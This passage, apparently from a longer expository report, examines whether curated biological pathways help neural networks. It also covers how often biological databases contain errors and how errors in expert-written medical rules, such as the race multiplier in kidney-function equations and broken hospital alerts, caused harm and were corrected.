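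This experiment differs from the Turin one on the same model in ways that could explain their apparently contradictory results. Pedersen and colleagues varied the starting weights but always tested on the same 102 patients, so their result shows that the difference is not an accident of training, but not that it would hold for other patients. In Turin the patients changed every time, which added variation that could hide a small difference. Pedersen and colleagues also seem to have used the looser shuffle, since they do not mention keeping the size of each pathway. In Turin, P-NET's averages with shuffled connections were all below its average with the real ones, by 0.003 to 0.012. The two results are consistent if Reactome's connections give P-NET a real but very small advantage.

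*Knowledge Graph modulated Deep Learning for Limited-Sample Clinical Data Analysis* (Xue, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Its program builds a separate gene network for each patient. It selects the 20% of genes whose activity is most unusual within that patient's sample, looks up every pathway that contains them in WikiPathways, another public database, and merges the gene-to-gene links from those pathways. A graph neural network, which updates the values at each node using those of its neighbours, then makes a prediction from the merged network.

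The researchers ran both the loosest and the strictest control:

| Task | Accuracy with real links | Loss, same number of links | Loss, same links per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer from RNA in blood | 89.2% | 16.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Telling 32 cancer types apart | 92.4% | 24.2 points | 15.3 points |
| Localised or metastatic prostate cancer | about 98% | 1.55 points | 0.78 points |

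In the task with 32 cancer types, randomizing the links but keeping each gene's number of them recovered more than a third of the loss. That part of the benefit came from which genes are well connected, and the rest from the particular links. In the blood test, this stricter control did worse than the looser one, which is hard to explain biologically and may be chance. The smallest test group that could produce the three blood-test accuracies is 37 people, with 33, 27 and 25 correct answers. If that was its size, the real pathways led the random ones by only six and eight correct answers.

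Xue and colleagues describe only one split of patients into training and test sets, and they kept the version of each model that did best on the test set. Both choices make the exact figures less reliable. The result for 32 cancer types deserves more weight because it comes from many more patients and the losses are so large.

### A drug the model had not seen

Wong, Ho and colleagues (2025) report an even larger gap in *Biological Pathway Informed Models with Graph Attention Networks (GATs)*. They modelled just three genes, TP53, MDM2 and MDM4, which regulate one another in a feedback loop. The model had to predict the fourth measurement of the genes' activity from the previous three. The data covered untreated cells, cells with reduced TP53, and cells treated with nutlin, a drug that stops MDM2 from blocking p53. They trained the model on two of these conditions and tested it on the third.

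Averaged over the three tests, the squared error was 18.8 for an ordinary neural network and 3.57 for a graph network with the known interactions built in. For the drug nutlin alone, the errors were 50.4 and 10.0. Nutlin raised MDM2 up to 15 standard deviations above the normal levels in the training data, and the ordinary network's predictions did not follow the rise. The graph network also had an advantage because the researchers had deleted the link that nutlin blocks. With the link in place, its average error was 3.97, so most of the gap remains.

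But Wong and colleagues did not run a shuffled-graph control. The two models differ in their whole design, including how they share weights between genes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the biology. A control would have been easy because three genes have only six possible directed links. Each link can activate, inhibit or be absent, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible graphs, few enough to train them all. Wong and colleagues did train a version in which every gene was connected to every other, and it correctly learned which interactions activate and which inhibit. However, they report the pattern of its weights and not its prediction error, which would have been more useful to compare.

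### Possible reasons for the conflict

Xue and colleagues attribute their mixed results to signal strength. They argue that prostate tissue gives such a clear signal that the links hardly matter, while tumour RNA in blood is so diluted that a model needs pathways to combine its weak signals. The calculation with 25 genes shows how this could work. But signal strength does not explain the results from Turin. PASNet's task was hard, with an AUC of only 0.600, yet real pathways gave it no advantage. They also did not help when Caranzano and colleagues made the tasks harder by removing the best inputs.

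Sample size is another candidate, since prior knowledge should matter most when data are scarce. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, tested this in a simulation of how plants branch, where they had programmed every pathway themselves. With fewer than 1,600 training plants, the network with built-in pathways beat a dense one, and the gap closed as the number rose towards 20,000. But comparing it with a dense network doesn't isolate the effect of real pathways, because sparsity alone also helps most when data are scarce. In the Turin tests, four models had fewer than 300 samples each, and none did significantly better with real pathways than with random ones. Xue and colleagues found their largest loss in their large set of 32 cancers, though some of those cancers had few patients.

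The type of model may matter more. In P-NET every connection has its own weight, which training can reduce if the connection is useless. Most graph networks apply the same weights to all links, so they cannot switch off a random link that mixes unrelated genes. The accuracy of the links should therefore affect a graph network more than it affects P-NET. But two of the graph models in the Turin tests, PathGNN and GraphPath, did about as well with random links as with real ones.

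In Xue and colleagues' design, the links differ between patients, so they carry information about the patient as well as about biology. Rewiring each patient's network separately destroys both kinds of information, so the loss of accuracy overstates the value of the curated knowledge. Shuffling the gene names in WikiPathways once, before building any of the networks, would remove only the biological information.

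The quality of the tests probably explains part of the conflict. *TRAPS* (Banik, Ghafoor and colleagues, 2026) compared three pathway-based designs on 2,622 cancer patients, using the same data splits for all three. Most differences between the designs were too small to distinguish from chance. GraphPath had earlier reached an AUC of 0.92 for predicting which prostate cancer patients had received targeted drugs, but on only one split of the data. Its average over five splits was 0.79. An error of that size could create or hide most of the effects in this debate.

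Little work has tested how the choice of database affects results, as Selby and colleagues note. Xue and colleagues used gene-to-gene links from WikiPathways, while most of the models in Turin used lists of pathway members from Reactome or KEGG. A list shows that two genes belong to the same pathway but not which acts on which, and it may contain less useful knowledge. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same model with several databases and a shuffled copy of each.

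### Accuracy says little about the wiring

If shuffling every link leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, a few wrong links will hardly affect it either. In a shuffled network, a node labelled "cell cycle checkpoints" receives signals from unrelated genes, and the model is just as accurate. The predictions are therefore fairly safe from inherited errors, but testing them can't reveal those errors, so a hospital that had confirmed the accuracy of a pathway-wired model would still not know whether its pathways were right.

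Lists of important genes are no better as a check on whether real pathways help. Caranzano and colleagues looked up the 100 highest-ranked inputs from each version of DeepKEGG in a database of disease genes. The version with real pathways had 21 with a known link to tumours, and the shuffled version had 20. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes stood out equally clearly with real and random pathways. These similarities are not very surprising, because both versions receive the same genes as inputs and can learn which ones are informative. Familiar genes at the top of a ranking therefore don't show that the pathways helped to find them.

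A node's value may not reflect the biology it is named after, as *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) also points out. Kontolati and colleagues checked this in their simulated plants by comparing each node with the true quantity it was named after. Without any training on those quantities, the nodes for sucrose and two plant hormones matched them closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The node for a third hormone, which had little influence on branching, had a correlation of only 0.15.

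The match was less reliable in real maize. Kontolati and colleagues compared the values of gene nodes with the measured activity of the same genes, and many of the influential nodes matched the measurements moderately or well. However, the node for *zap1*, a gene already associated with flowering time, had the second-largest influence on the predictions, but its value had little relation to how active *zap1* was in the plants.

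## How often curated biological databases are wrong

The accuracy of a pathway-wired network does not reveal the errors it inherits from its database, so someone has to check the database itself. Few teams have measured how often entries are wrong, and the error rates they found range from under 2% to more than three quarters. The rate depends mainly on whether a person read the evidence for each entry or a program copied the entry from a similar one. Most of the measurements come from microbes and enzymes, so they are only a rough guide to the human pathways in P-NET.

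### From a paper to a database entry

A curator, usually a biologist with a doctorate, reads a published experiment and enters the relevant facts in the database with a citation. Curators must record many of these facts in a fixed vocabulary so that programs can compare them. For enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, this vocabulary is the set of Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers. In EC 2.1.1.1, the first 2 stands for enzymes that move a chemical group from one molecule to another, 2.1 for those that move groups with one carbon atom, and 2.1.1 for those that move methyl groups. The last number identifies a single reaction.

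Some errors are already in the source paper, and others arise during data entry. For *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?* (2017), Benson, Watterson and colleagues collected the measurements needed to simulate how cells make cholesterol and checked each one against its original source. One paper gave a value as 10 μM in its abstract and 10 mM in the main text, a thousandfold difference. The other errors came from data entry. BRENDA, an enzyme database, credited one value to a paper that did not contain it. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, listed three inhibitors of the enzyme HMGCR under a different enzyme, HMGCS1, and listed some results from yeast and rats under a human enzyme.

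Experiments have established the functions of only a tiny share of known proteins, so programs assign functions to most of the rest. They compare a new protein's amino acid sequence with those already in a database and copy the function of a close match. This often works, but similar proteins can do different things. *ENZYMAP* (Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues, 2014) describes a surface protein of the Nipah virus that closely resembles a family of viral enzymes in both sequence and shape but has no enzyme activity. Even Swiss-Prot, the hand-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, listed it as an enzyme until July 2008.

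### Checking entries against their papers

*Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) measured how faithfully curators reported their sources in EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *E. coli*, and the Candida Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. A web service picked genes at random. For each gene, a checker chose up to five facts and looked for them in the cited papers. No checker worked at the institution that ran the database they were checking, but half were curators of the other database.

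The checkers initially marked 8 of 358 facts in EcoCyc and 13 of 275 in the Candida database as wrong. Curators then reviewed these cases with them and found that some of the facts were in the cited paper after all. Four others were true but had the wrong citation, and the team decided not to count these as errors. That left five errors in each database, or 1.40% for EcoCyc and 1.82% for the Candida database. With so few errors the rates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals extend to 2.79% and 3.64%. An earlier check of protein interactions in several databases had found 22 errors in 574 facts, or 3.8%.

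Leaving out wrong citations makes sense if the question is whether an entry would mislead a biologist. An auditor who wants to trace an entry to its evidence would count wrong citations too, which raises the error rates to about 2.0% and 2.5%.

The errors were easy to overlook. One curator assigned the function of a whole transporter complex to ArtQ, a protein that is only one part of it. Another missed a figure and relied on a confusingly worded summary in the text. EcoCyc has 19 programs that check for faults such as impossible EC numbers or genes located beyond the end of a chromosome, but Keseler and colleagues think such programs are unlikely to catch factual errors like these.

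The study tested whether an entry matches its source paper, not whether the entry is true. An entry passes even if later experiments refuted the paper, just as the outdated limit in the solvent table passed its original check.

*Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase* (2022) reports a test that comes closer to measuring the error rate of Reactome, the source of P-NET's wiring. Curators used ten cancer-related pathways to predict what would happen to a pathway's outputs if one of its starting components became more or less active. Their predictions agreed with published experiments in 670 of 847 cases, or about 79%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The remaining 21% is not the share of Reactome that is wrong, because one faulty or missing link can spoil several predictions, and some of the experiments may have used cells in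 which the pathway works differently.

### An enzyme class that is mostly wrong

The error rate can be far higher where programs have copied the entries. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases (EC 1.1.3.15), in the laboratory. These enzymes use oxygen to convert small acids such as lactate. In 2017 BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but only 17 had support from experiments or hand curation. Of those, 14 came from eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), although over 90% of the class was bacterial. All the well-studied members contain the same domain, a section of protein that folds into a recognisable unit, but only 22.5% of the listed sequences seemed to have it.

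Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences from across the class and used *E. coli* to produce the proteins, 65 of which were soluble enough to test. They mixed each of the 65 with six acids, one at a time, and used a dye to detect hydrogen peroxide, a product of the expected reaction.

- Of the 24 proteins with the usual domain, 14 worked as BRENDA said and 10 were inactive.
- Of the 41 without it, six acted on only one of the acids, which is unusual for this class. The other 35 were inactive or showed no consistent pattern.

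Further tests on proteins without the domain revealed four other functions. Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the class is misannotated. They inferred this figure from the share of sequences that lack the domain, and they tested only 41 of those sequences. Some proteins may also have been inactive because they folded wrongly in *E. coli*. But the sequences without the domain have so little in common with the known oxidases that there was never much reason to put them in this class.

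By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences. The number with the usual domain had fallen by 11, so the estimated share of wrong entries rose to 87%. Rembeza and Engqvist cautiously suggest that part of the problem began when biochemists mistook a newly discovered enzyme for an oxidase. The enzyme received this EC number, and programs then copied the number to related enzymes. The group of sequences resembling this enzyme grew from 379 to 650 in about two and a half years.

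The researchers chose this enzyme class partly because it is easy to test, so its error rate may not be typical. They therefore also compared sequences by computer across all of BRENDA. About 18% shared less than a quarter of their amino acids with the nearest well-studied enzyme of their class, which is too little to assume the same function. The true error rate could be lower, because most of these proteins are untested and some may be labeled correctly, or higher, because more similar sequences can also have the wrong label.

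### A dash mistaken for a match

Ambiguous vocabulary can also cause automatic errors. Curators sometimes replace the last part of an EC number with a dash, as in 1.1.1.-, because they do not know the exact reaction or because it has no official number yet. Two enzymes with the same partial number may therefore do entirely different things. Green and Karp (2005), in *Genome annotation errors in pathway databases due to semantic ambiguity*, found that the pathway database KEGG had nevertheless linked genes to reactions because their partial numbers matched, and suspected that an automatic matching step was responsible. KEGG had linked three *E. coli* genes to 15 different reactions, although experiments had shown that two of the genes each have a single function.

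In January 2005, KEGG linked 869 *E. coli* genes to reactions, 135 of them through partial EC numbers. Green and Karp checked those 135 against experimental results recorded in EcoCyc and UniProt. Where there were no results, they judged whether one enzyme could plausibly carry out all the varied reactions linked to the gene. They concluded that 58 of the genes (59 in their table) had wrong assignments, which is 43% of the 135 but only about 7% of the 869. Another 39 had correct assignments, and most of the rest had incomplete records or no reaction at all. Green and Karp worked at the institute that develops EcoCyc, and the institute had an interest in the comparison. The numbers are also more than 20 years old, and KEGG had already corrected the assignment of at least one gene by the time the paper came out.

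Such errors multiply when researchers use a pathway to generate training examples. A common method is to treat every pair of genes in a pathway as an example of two genes that work together. A pathway with 21 genes gives

21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs

If one gene does not belong there, 20 of these pairs are wrong, so an error rate of about 5% in the genes becomes almost 10% in the examples.

Green and Karp proposed writing a question mark for an unknown reaction and an "n" for one that has no number yet. Silveira and colleagues noticed that Swiss-Prot later began using the "n".

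### Why copied entries are so much worse

An earlier study, summarised by Silveira and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison because it applied the same method to several databases. The error rate in Swiss-Prot was close to 0% for most of the 37 well-studied enzyme families. In KEGG and two largely automatic protein databases, it ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes. But about 70% of the Swiss-Prot entries in one family were wrong, even though Swiss-Prot is reviewed by hand.

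A curator reads about an experiment on the protein in question, while a copying program only has its resemblance to another protein. Errors also build up when programs copy from entries that are themselves copies. If a share e of the original entries is wrong, and each round of copying gives a protein the wrong function with probability q, then after k rounds the share of wrong entries is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)^k

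as long as no mistake happens to correct an earlier one. With e = 1.6%, about the rate that Keseler and colleagues found, and an invented q of 10%, three rounds raise the share to 28%. And while a curator's slip usually affects one entry, a faulty copy can pass to every relative of the protein.

*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) counts the changes curators made to the automatic annotations of ten microbial genomes. It estimates that an average of 13% of proteins received a meaningful change to their listed function, from 5.3% in the least affected genome to 22.7% in the most affected. This figure may overstate the error rate, because it includes proteins that previously had no listed function and vague descriptions that became more precise. It may also miss errors, because curators could correct only proteins that someone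 had studied. The study did not measure how much the changes improved accuracy.

Curating a genome took between two weeks and three months of one person's work. More than 100,000 bacterial genomes have been sequenced, so at two weeks each, curating them all would take one person nearly 4,000 years. Hand-checked entries will therefore remain a small minority. In 2021 they made up only 0.3% of UniProt's nearly 185 million proteins, according to Rembeza and Engqvist.

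### Missing entries

A database can be almost free of errors and still lack most of what is known. Two separate measures capture this:

precision = correct entries / all entries

recall = correct entries / all facts that belong in the database

Keseler and colleagues measured precision at about 98%. They did not measure recall, because checkers would have had to learn exactly which facts each database is meant to include.

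In *From prior knowledge to data-informed models*, a September 2026 review, Klemmer, Hemedan and colleagues cite an estimate that Pathway Commons, which combines many pathway databases, covers only about 1 to 3% of the biomedical literature. It could cover a larger share of the known interactions between molecules, because many papers report none and others repeat known ones. But the estimate does show how little of the literature curators can get through, and Klemmer and colleagues add that curated databases lag behind recent research.

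Automatic annotation assigned 206 metabolic pathways to *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, a bacterium used in food production. Curators in the BioCyc project removed 74 that were unsupported and added 69 that were missing.

Some facts are missing because nobody has done the experiment. In the Reactome test, the ten pathways produced 4,968 possible predictions, but published results existed for only 847 of them.

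Programs that read papers could fill some of the gaps. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) warn that such programs make many errors, and they combine several programs with curated databases to filter out unreliable results. Accepting some wrong entries to have fewer missing ones may be worthwhile for a pathway-wired network, because training can weaken a false connection but cannot create a missing one.

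### Trained models make similar mistakes

Learning from data does not avoid these problems if the data come from the same databases. DeepECTransformer is a neural network that predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. Its developers trained it on UniProt entries, then applied it to 453 *E. coli* proteins whose function was supposedly unknown. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) checked every prediction by hand against databases and published experiments.

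| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than what was known | 27 |
| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 245 |

More than half the predictions were wrong, and many of the correct ones were in the training data. The model probably does better on ordinary proteins. These 453 were unusually hard, since biologists had failed to identify them even in one of the best-studied organisms.

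In 42 of the 245 wrong predictions, the model gave a protein the function of a close relative, the same mistake copying programs make. Other errors seem to come from a tendency to fall back on common labels. The model classed 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, although none resembles one. It also predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. A biologist would have rejected that prediction, but the model had no information about which substances the bacterium makes.

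De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues describe several ways databases mislabel proteins, but they do not trace any of the 245 errors to a particular wrong label. Their results show that a trained model can make the same kinds of mistakes as a database and add its own, but not how many of its mistakes came from the database.

### One connection or one label among many

If a database wrongly lists a gene under a pathway, the error appears in a pathway-wired network as a single 1 in the mask. An engineer can trace the error to its database entry and change the 1 to a 0 before retraining. When curators publish a corrected version of the database, a simple program can list every changed connection.

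The same kind of error in a training label has no fixed place in the network. Take n proteins so similar that a model cannot tell them apart, k of which have the wrong label. The model gives all of them the same probability p of having the function named by that label. With the usual loss for this kind of task, their contribution is

L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

The slope is zero at p = k/n, so the model does best when the probability it gives the wrong function equals the share of labels that are wrong. If one label in 50 is wrong, p is 0.02 and the model predicts the correct function. If programs have copied the error to 40 of the 50, p is 0.8 and the model predicts the wrong one. Learning from many labels therefore protects against isolated errors like those in EcoCyc, but not against copied errors like those in EC 1.1.3.15.

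Copied errors are also hard to remove. Deleting one of the 40 wrong labels and retraining lowers p only from 0.80 to 39/49, or about 0.796, so an engineer who tested that label alone would conclude that it hardly mattered. Fixing the error means removing every copy, and the copies are rarely easy to find in databases. Silveira and colleagues observe that corrections spread through databases slowly. Rembeza and Engqvist discovered four functions among the mislabelled proteins and found published descriptions of all four, but only one of those papers had led to a correction in UniProt.

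Errors in labels are easier to detect because a program can compare thousands of labels and flag those that don't fit. Silveira and colleagues trained a program on successive releases of Swiss-Prot to predict which EC numbers curators would change. But such a program will have trouble when most of the labels it learns from are wrong. Checking for the usual domain worked in EC 1.1.3.15 because it used knowledge from outside the labels.

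Rules written by experts can supply such knowledge, but they are sometimes wrong too. Rembeza and Engqvist ran the sequences through HAMAP, a set of expert-written rules for assigning functions to proteins. HAMAP classed none of them as S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, which removed the false oxidases but also missed the 14 proteins that had worked as oxidases in the laboratory. It assigned 685 sequences to the enzyme that biochemists had once mistaken for an oxidase. That was right for some, but others act on a different substance.

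## Kidney formulas and clinical alerts written by experts

The equations that doctors use to estimate kidney function fit on one line, so an error in them is easier to spot than one among thousands of database entries. Even so, from 1999 to 2021 the standard American versions contained a multiplier for Black patients that made their kidneys look healthier than those of other people with the same test result, so thousands of them lost time on the transplant waiting list.

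### From a blood test to an estimate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. In healthy adults under 60 it is above 90. People whose rate is below 15 eventually need a transplant or dialysis, which cleans the blood artificially. Measuring the rate directly requires an infusion and carefully timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. The estimate (eGFR) is rough because creatinine levels also depend on muscle mass, diet and some medicines (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, 2023).

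In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that came into wide use. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 [if Black]

*Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives the full version, which has different constants for women and for lower creatinine levels.

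Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, four times the 0.9 in the formula. Without the multiplier, his estimate is

141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 18.57

If his record lists him as Black, the result becomes 18.57 × 1.159 = 21.52. Rounded to whole numbers, the same blood sample gives 19 or 22, depending on the race in his record.

That difference matters under the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which governs transplants in the United States. An adult on the kidney list starts to accumulate waiting time when the eGFR is 20 or lower, or when dialysis begins, and people with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the OPTN's board, uses the same pair of numbers, 22 and 19. In effect, the multiplier gave Black patients a stricter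 threshold, because their eGFR had to fall to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3, on the scale that applied to everyone else. Someone losing 1.5 units a year would take nearly two years to get from 20 to 17.3.

The equation is completely predictable, and anyone can see which factor caused the difference between the two men's estimates. Because the equation is open, readers can also spot mistakes in copying it. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, misprints the multiplier as 1.59, which would raise the man's estimate to 30. A careful reader can catch the error because the same passage gives the underlying difference as 15.9%.

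### Where the multiplier came from

The multiplier first appeared in 1999, in an equation from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets and blood pressure control. The researchers measured GFR directly in 1,628 patients, fitted the equation to 1,070 of them and tested it on the other 558. Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants of the same age and sex with the same measured GFR, so an equation that ignored race would, on average, have underestimated Black participants' kidney function. The researchers therefore added a multiplier for Black patients, which was 1.21 in the version that doctors later used.

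To explain the difference, they cited studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average. According to Mohottige and colleagues, those studies had serious flaws, such as convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. The trial's racial data were also crude, because staff had assigned each participant's group by skin colour and the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as white.

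The 2009 equation drew on ten studies, including the MDRD study. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR averaged 15.9% higher in Black participants than in the others, so the equation multiplies its estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. But 1,807 of the Black participants came from a single trial of people with high blood pressure. That trial included no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants earned less than $15,000 a year.

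The multiplier was therefore partly learned. Statisticians calculated its value from data, but experts decided to include race in the equation. Once the equation was published, later patients' results could not change the value.

The equation applied the average difference found in those studies to every Black patient, whatever had caused it. It performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and it substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people with African ancestry living in Europe. If ancestry itself had caused the difference, the multiplier should have worked for these populations too. At best, the multiplier was correct for the people in the original studies, and doctors also used it for people for whom it was wrong.

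Doctors could see the multiplier's effect on lab reports, because large commercial laboratories such as Labcorp and Quest printed two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The multiplier survived for so long because many specialists regarded it as an improvement. The 1976 equation that preceded the MDRD equation was based on 249 Canadian men whose race nobody had recorded, and Mohottige and colleagues note that people saw the MDRD equation as an advance in equity because its data included Black patients. An auditor could find the multiplier in seconds, but deciding that it was wrong took a long argument about what can be inferred about a person's body from their race.

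### An equation without race

Kidney specialists formally re-examined the race multiplier in 2020. In March 2021 the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation said that race is a social construct, not a biological one, and later that year CKD-EPI published a new equation without the multiplier.

The simplest change would have been to delete the 1.159. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that this would class another 981,038 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Europe's federation of laboratory medicine supports the 2009 equation in this form. CKD-EPI instead fitted a new equation to patients of all races together. For the same kind of patient as before, it is

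eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The man in the example now gets an estimate of 19.7 regardless of his race. That is between his two old estimates and just low enough for him to accrue waiting time.

The new equation also tends to estimate kidney function slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes one study in which leaving out race caused only modest bias and another in which it made the estimates clearly less accurate. Both teams thought cystatin C, a different blood marker, was promising because equations that use it are about equally accurate with or without race.

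Unlike a typing error in a table, the multiplier improved the average fit in the studies behind it. The harm came from how hospitals used the result. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, yet under the equation they had to be sicker before they qualified for help. Testing the equation's accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the harm also depended on the OPTN's threshold of 20.

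### Giving back waiting time

The OPTN banned race-based estimates on July 27, 2022, but the ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In December the OPTN's board voted to restore it, and the policy took effect on January 5, 2023. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* announced the change. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is a non-profit that ran the transplant system for the government.) The committees behind the policy had planned to make the search for affected patients voluntary, but they made it compulsory after overwhelming support for this in the public consultation.

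Each transplant programme had to go through its list and find old test results in which the multiplier had kept a Black candidate above 20. A candidate whose estimate was 22 with the multiplier and 19 without it qualified for earlier waiting time. Estimates of 14 and 11 did not qualify a candidate on the basis of that test, because both were already below the threshold. A single old laboratory report was enough if it showed both estimates. Otherwise the programme could submit the old race-based estimate with a new calculation. This kind of repair is possible only because the formula is public and simple, so anyone with the old creatinine result can work out what the patient's estimate should have been.

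The *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that the OPTN had corrected the waiting times of 13,528 patients by January 2024. The median correction was 1.7 years, a quarter were longer than 2.9 years, and the longest was 21 years. By June 2025 the number of patients had risen to 21,119, with 51,061 years of waiting time restored in total, according to a study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi and reported by HealthDay (2026). After the policy began, transplants to Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then slowly declined, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

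The ban itself probably helped too. The *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. The share of transplants that went to Black patients rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Among Black patients joining the list, the share who qualified only by starting dialysis fell from 63% to 52%. The second period overlaps with the waiting-time policy, so it is unclear how much each contributed to these changes. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but also in every other group.

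Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a correction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Some patients learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Some hospitals may also have lacked the staff to track down years-old results, which were often in another hospital's files. All 230 active programmes confirmed that they had finished the search, but the OPTN did not require them to submit a list of the candidates they had checked. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a 2025 proposal that would require programmes to write down which sources they search and keep a record of each search. The correction covers only people on the waiting list, so it could not help those who had already died or whose doctors had never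 referred them.

Responsibility is also in dispute. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a Black veteran who blames the multiplier for delaying his transplant can proceed with his lawsuit against UNOS. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has argued, in a proposed class action, that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores. One organisation wrote the threshold and another wrote the equation, so an audit of either document alone could have missed the harm from combining them.

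### An error learned from medical bills

A program that learns from data can put Black patients at a similar disadvantage without using race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically considered those in the top 3% for the extra care.

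The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sicker people need more treatment, but cost also depends on whether people can get treatment and whether they trust their doctors. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The program learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients at the threshold for the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

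Reading the program's list of inputs would not have revealed the error, because race was not on it. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed it, because the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. To find the error, the researchers needed the scores of nearly 50,000 patients, along with their race, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also had to know what the developers had trained the program to predict. Outsiders rarely get all this information for a commercial product.

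Once the researchers had found the error, it was fairly easy to reduce. The developers confirmed the bias in their own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to try a new training target that combined health with cost. The gap in chronic illnesses between Black and white patients with the same score shrank by 84%. Nobody had to settle a question of biology first, as they did with the kidney equation.

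The program did well at the task its developers had set, which was to predict cost. The fault lay in that task, so this was not purely an error of learning. Choosing to predict cost was as much a human decision as putting race in the kidney equation, but it was not visible in the finished program.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Errors in written rules can be harder to see than they were in the kidney equation, as hospital alerts show. Many electronic record systems contain if-then rules, much like MYCIN's, that remind doctors about tests or warn them about drugs. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues described four such rules or groups of rules that had gone wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

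One concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid gland. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
IF   the patient's drug list contains code 40 (amiodarone)
AND  the patient has taken it for at least a year
AND  there has been no thyroid test in the past year
THEN suggest a thyroid test
```

In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Its medical content was still correct, so a doctor checking it would have found nothing wrong. The alert still appeared for patients who already had the old code on their records but not for new patients, so the number of alerts fell gradually. The fault lasted for years. Wright discovered it by chance when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration of the system.

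The other cases had different causes. An accidental edit disabled a reminder to test young children for lead. A software upgrade set off large numbers of false alerts, including a suggestion to order a mammogram for a baby boy. A fault in an outside service that sorts drugs into classes led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one. In a survey by the same researchers, 27 of 29 hospital informatics chiefs had seen at least one malfunction of this kind, and about two thirds saw one at least once a year. The sample is small, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer.

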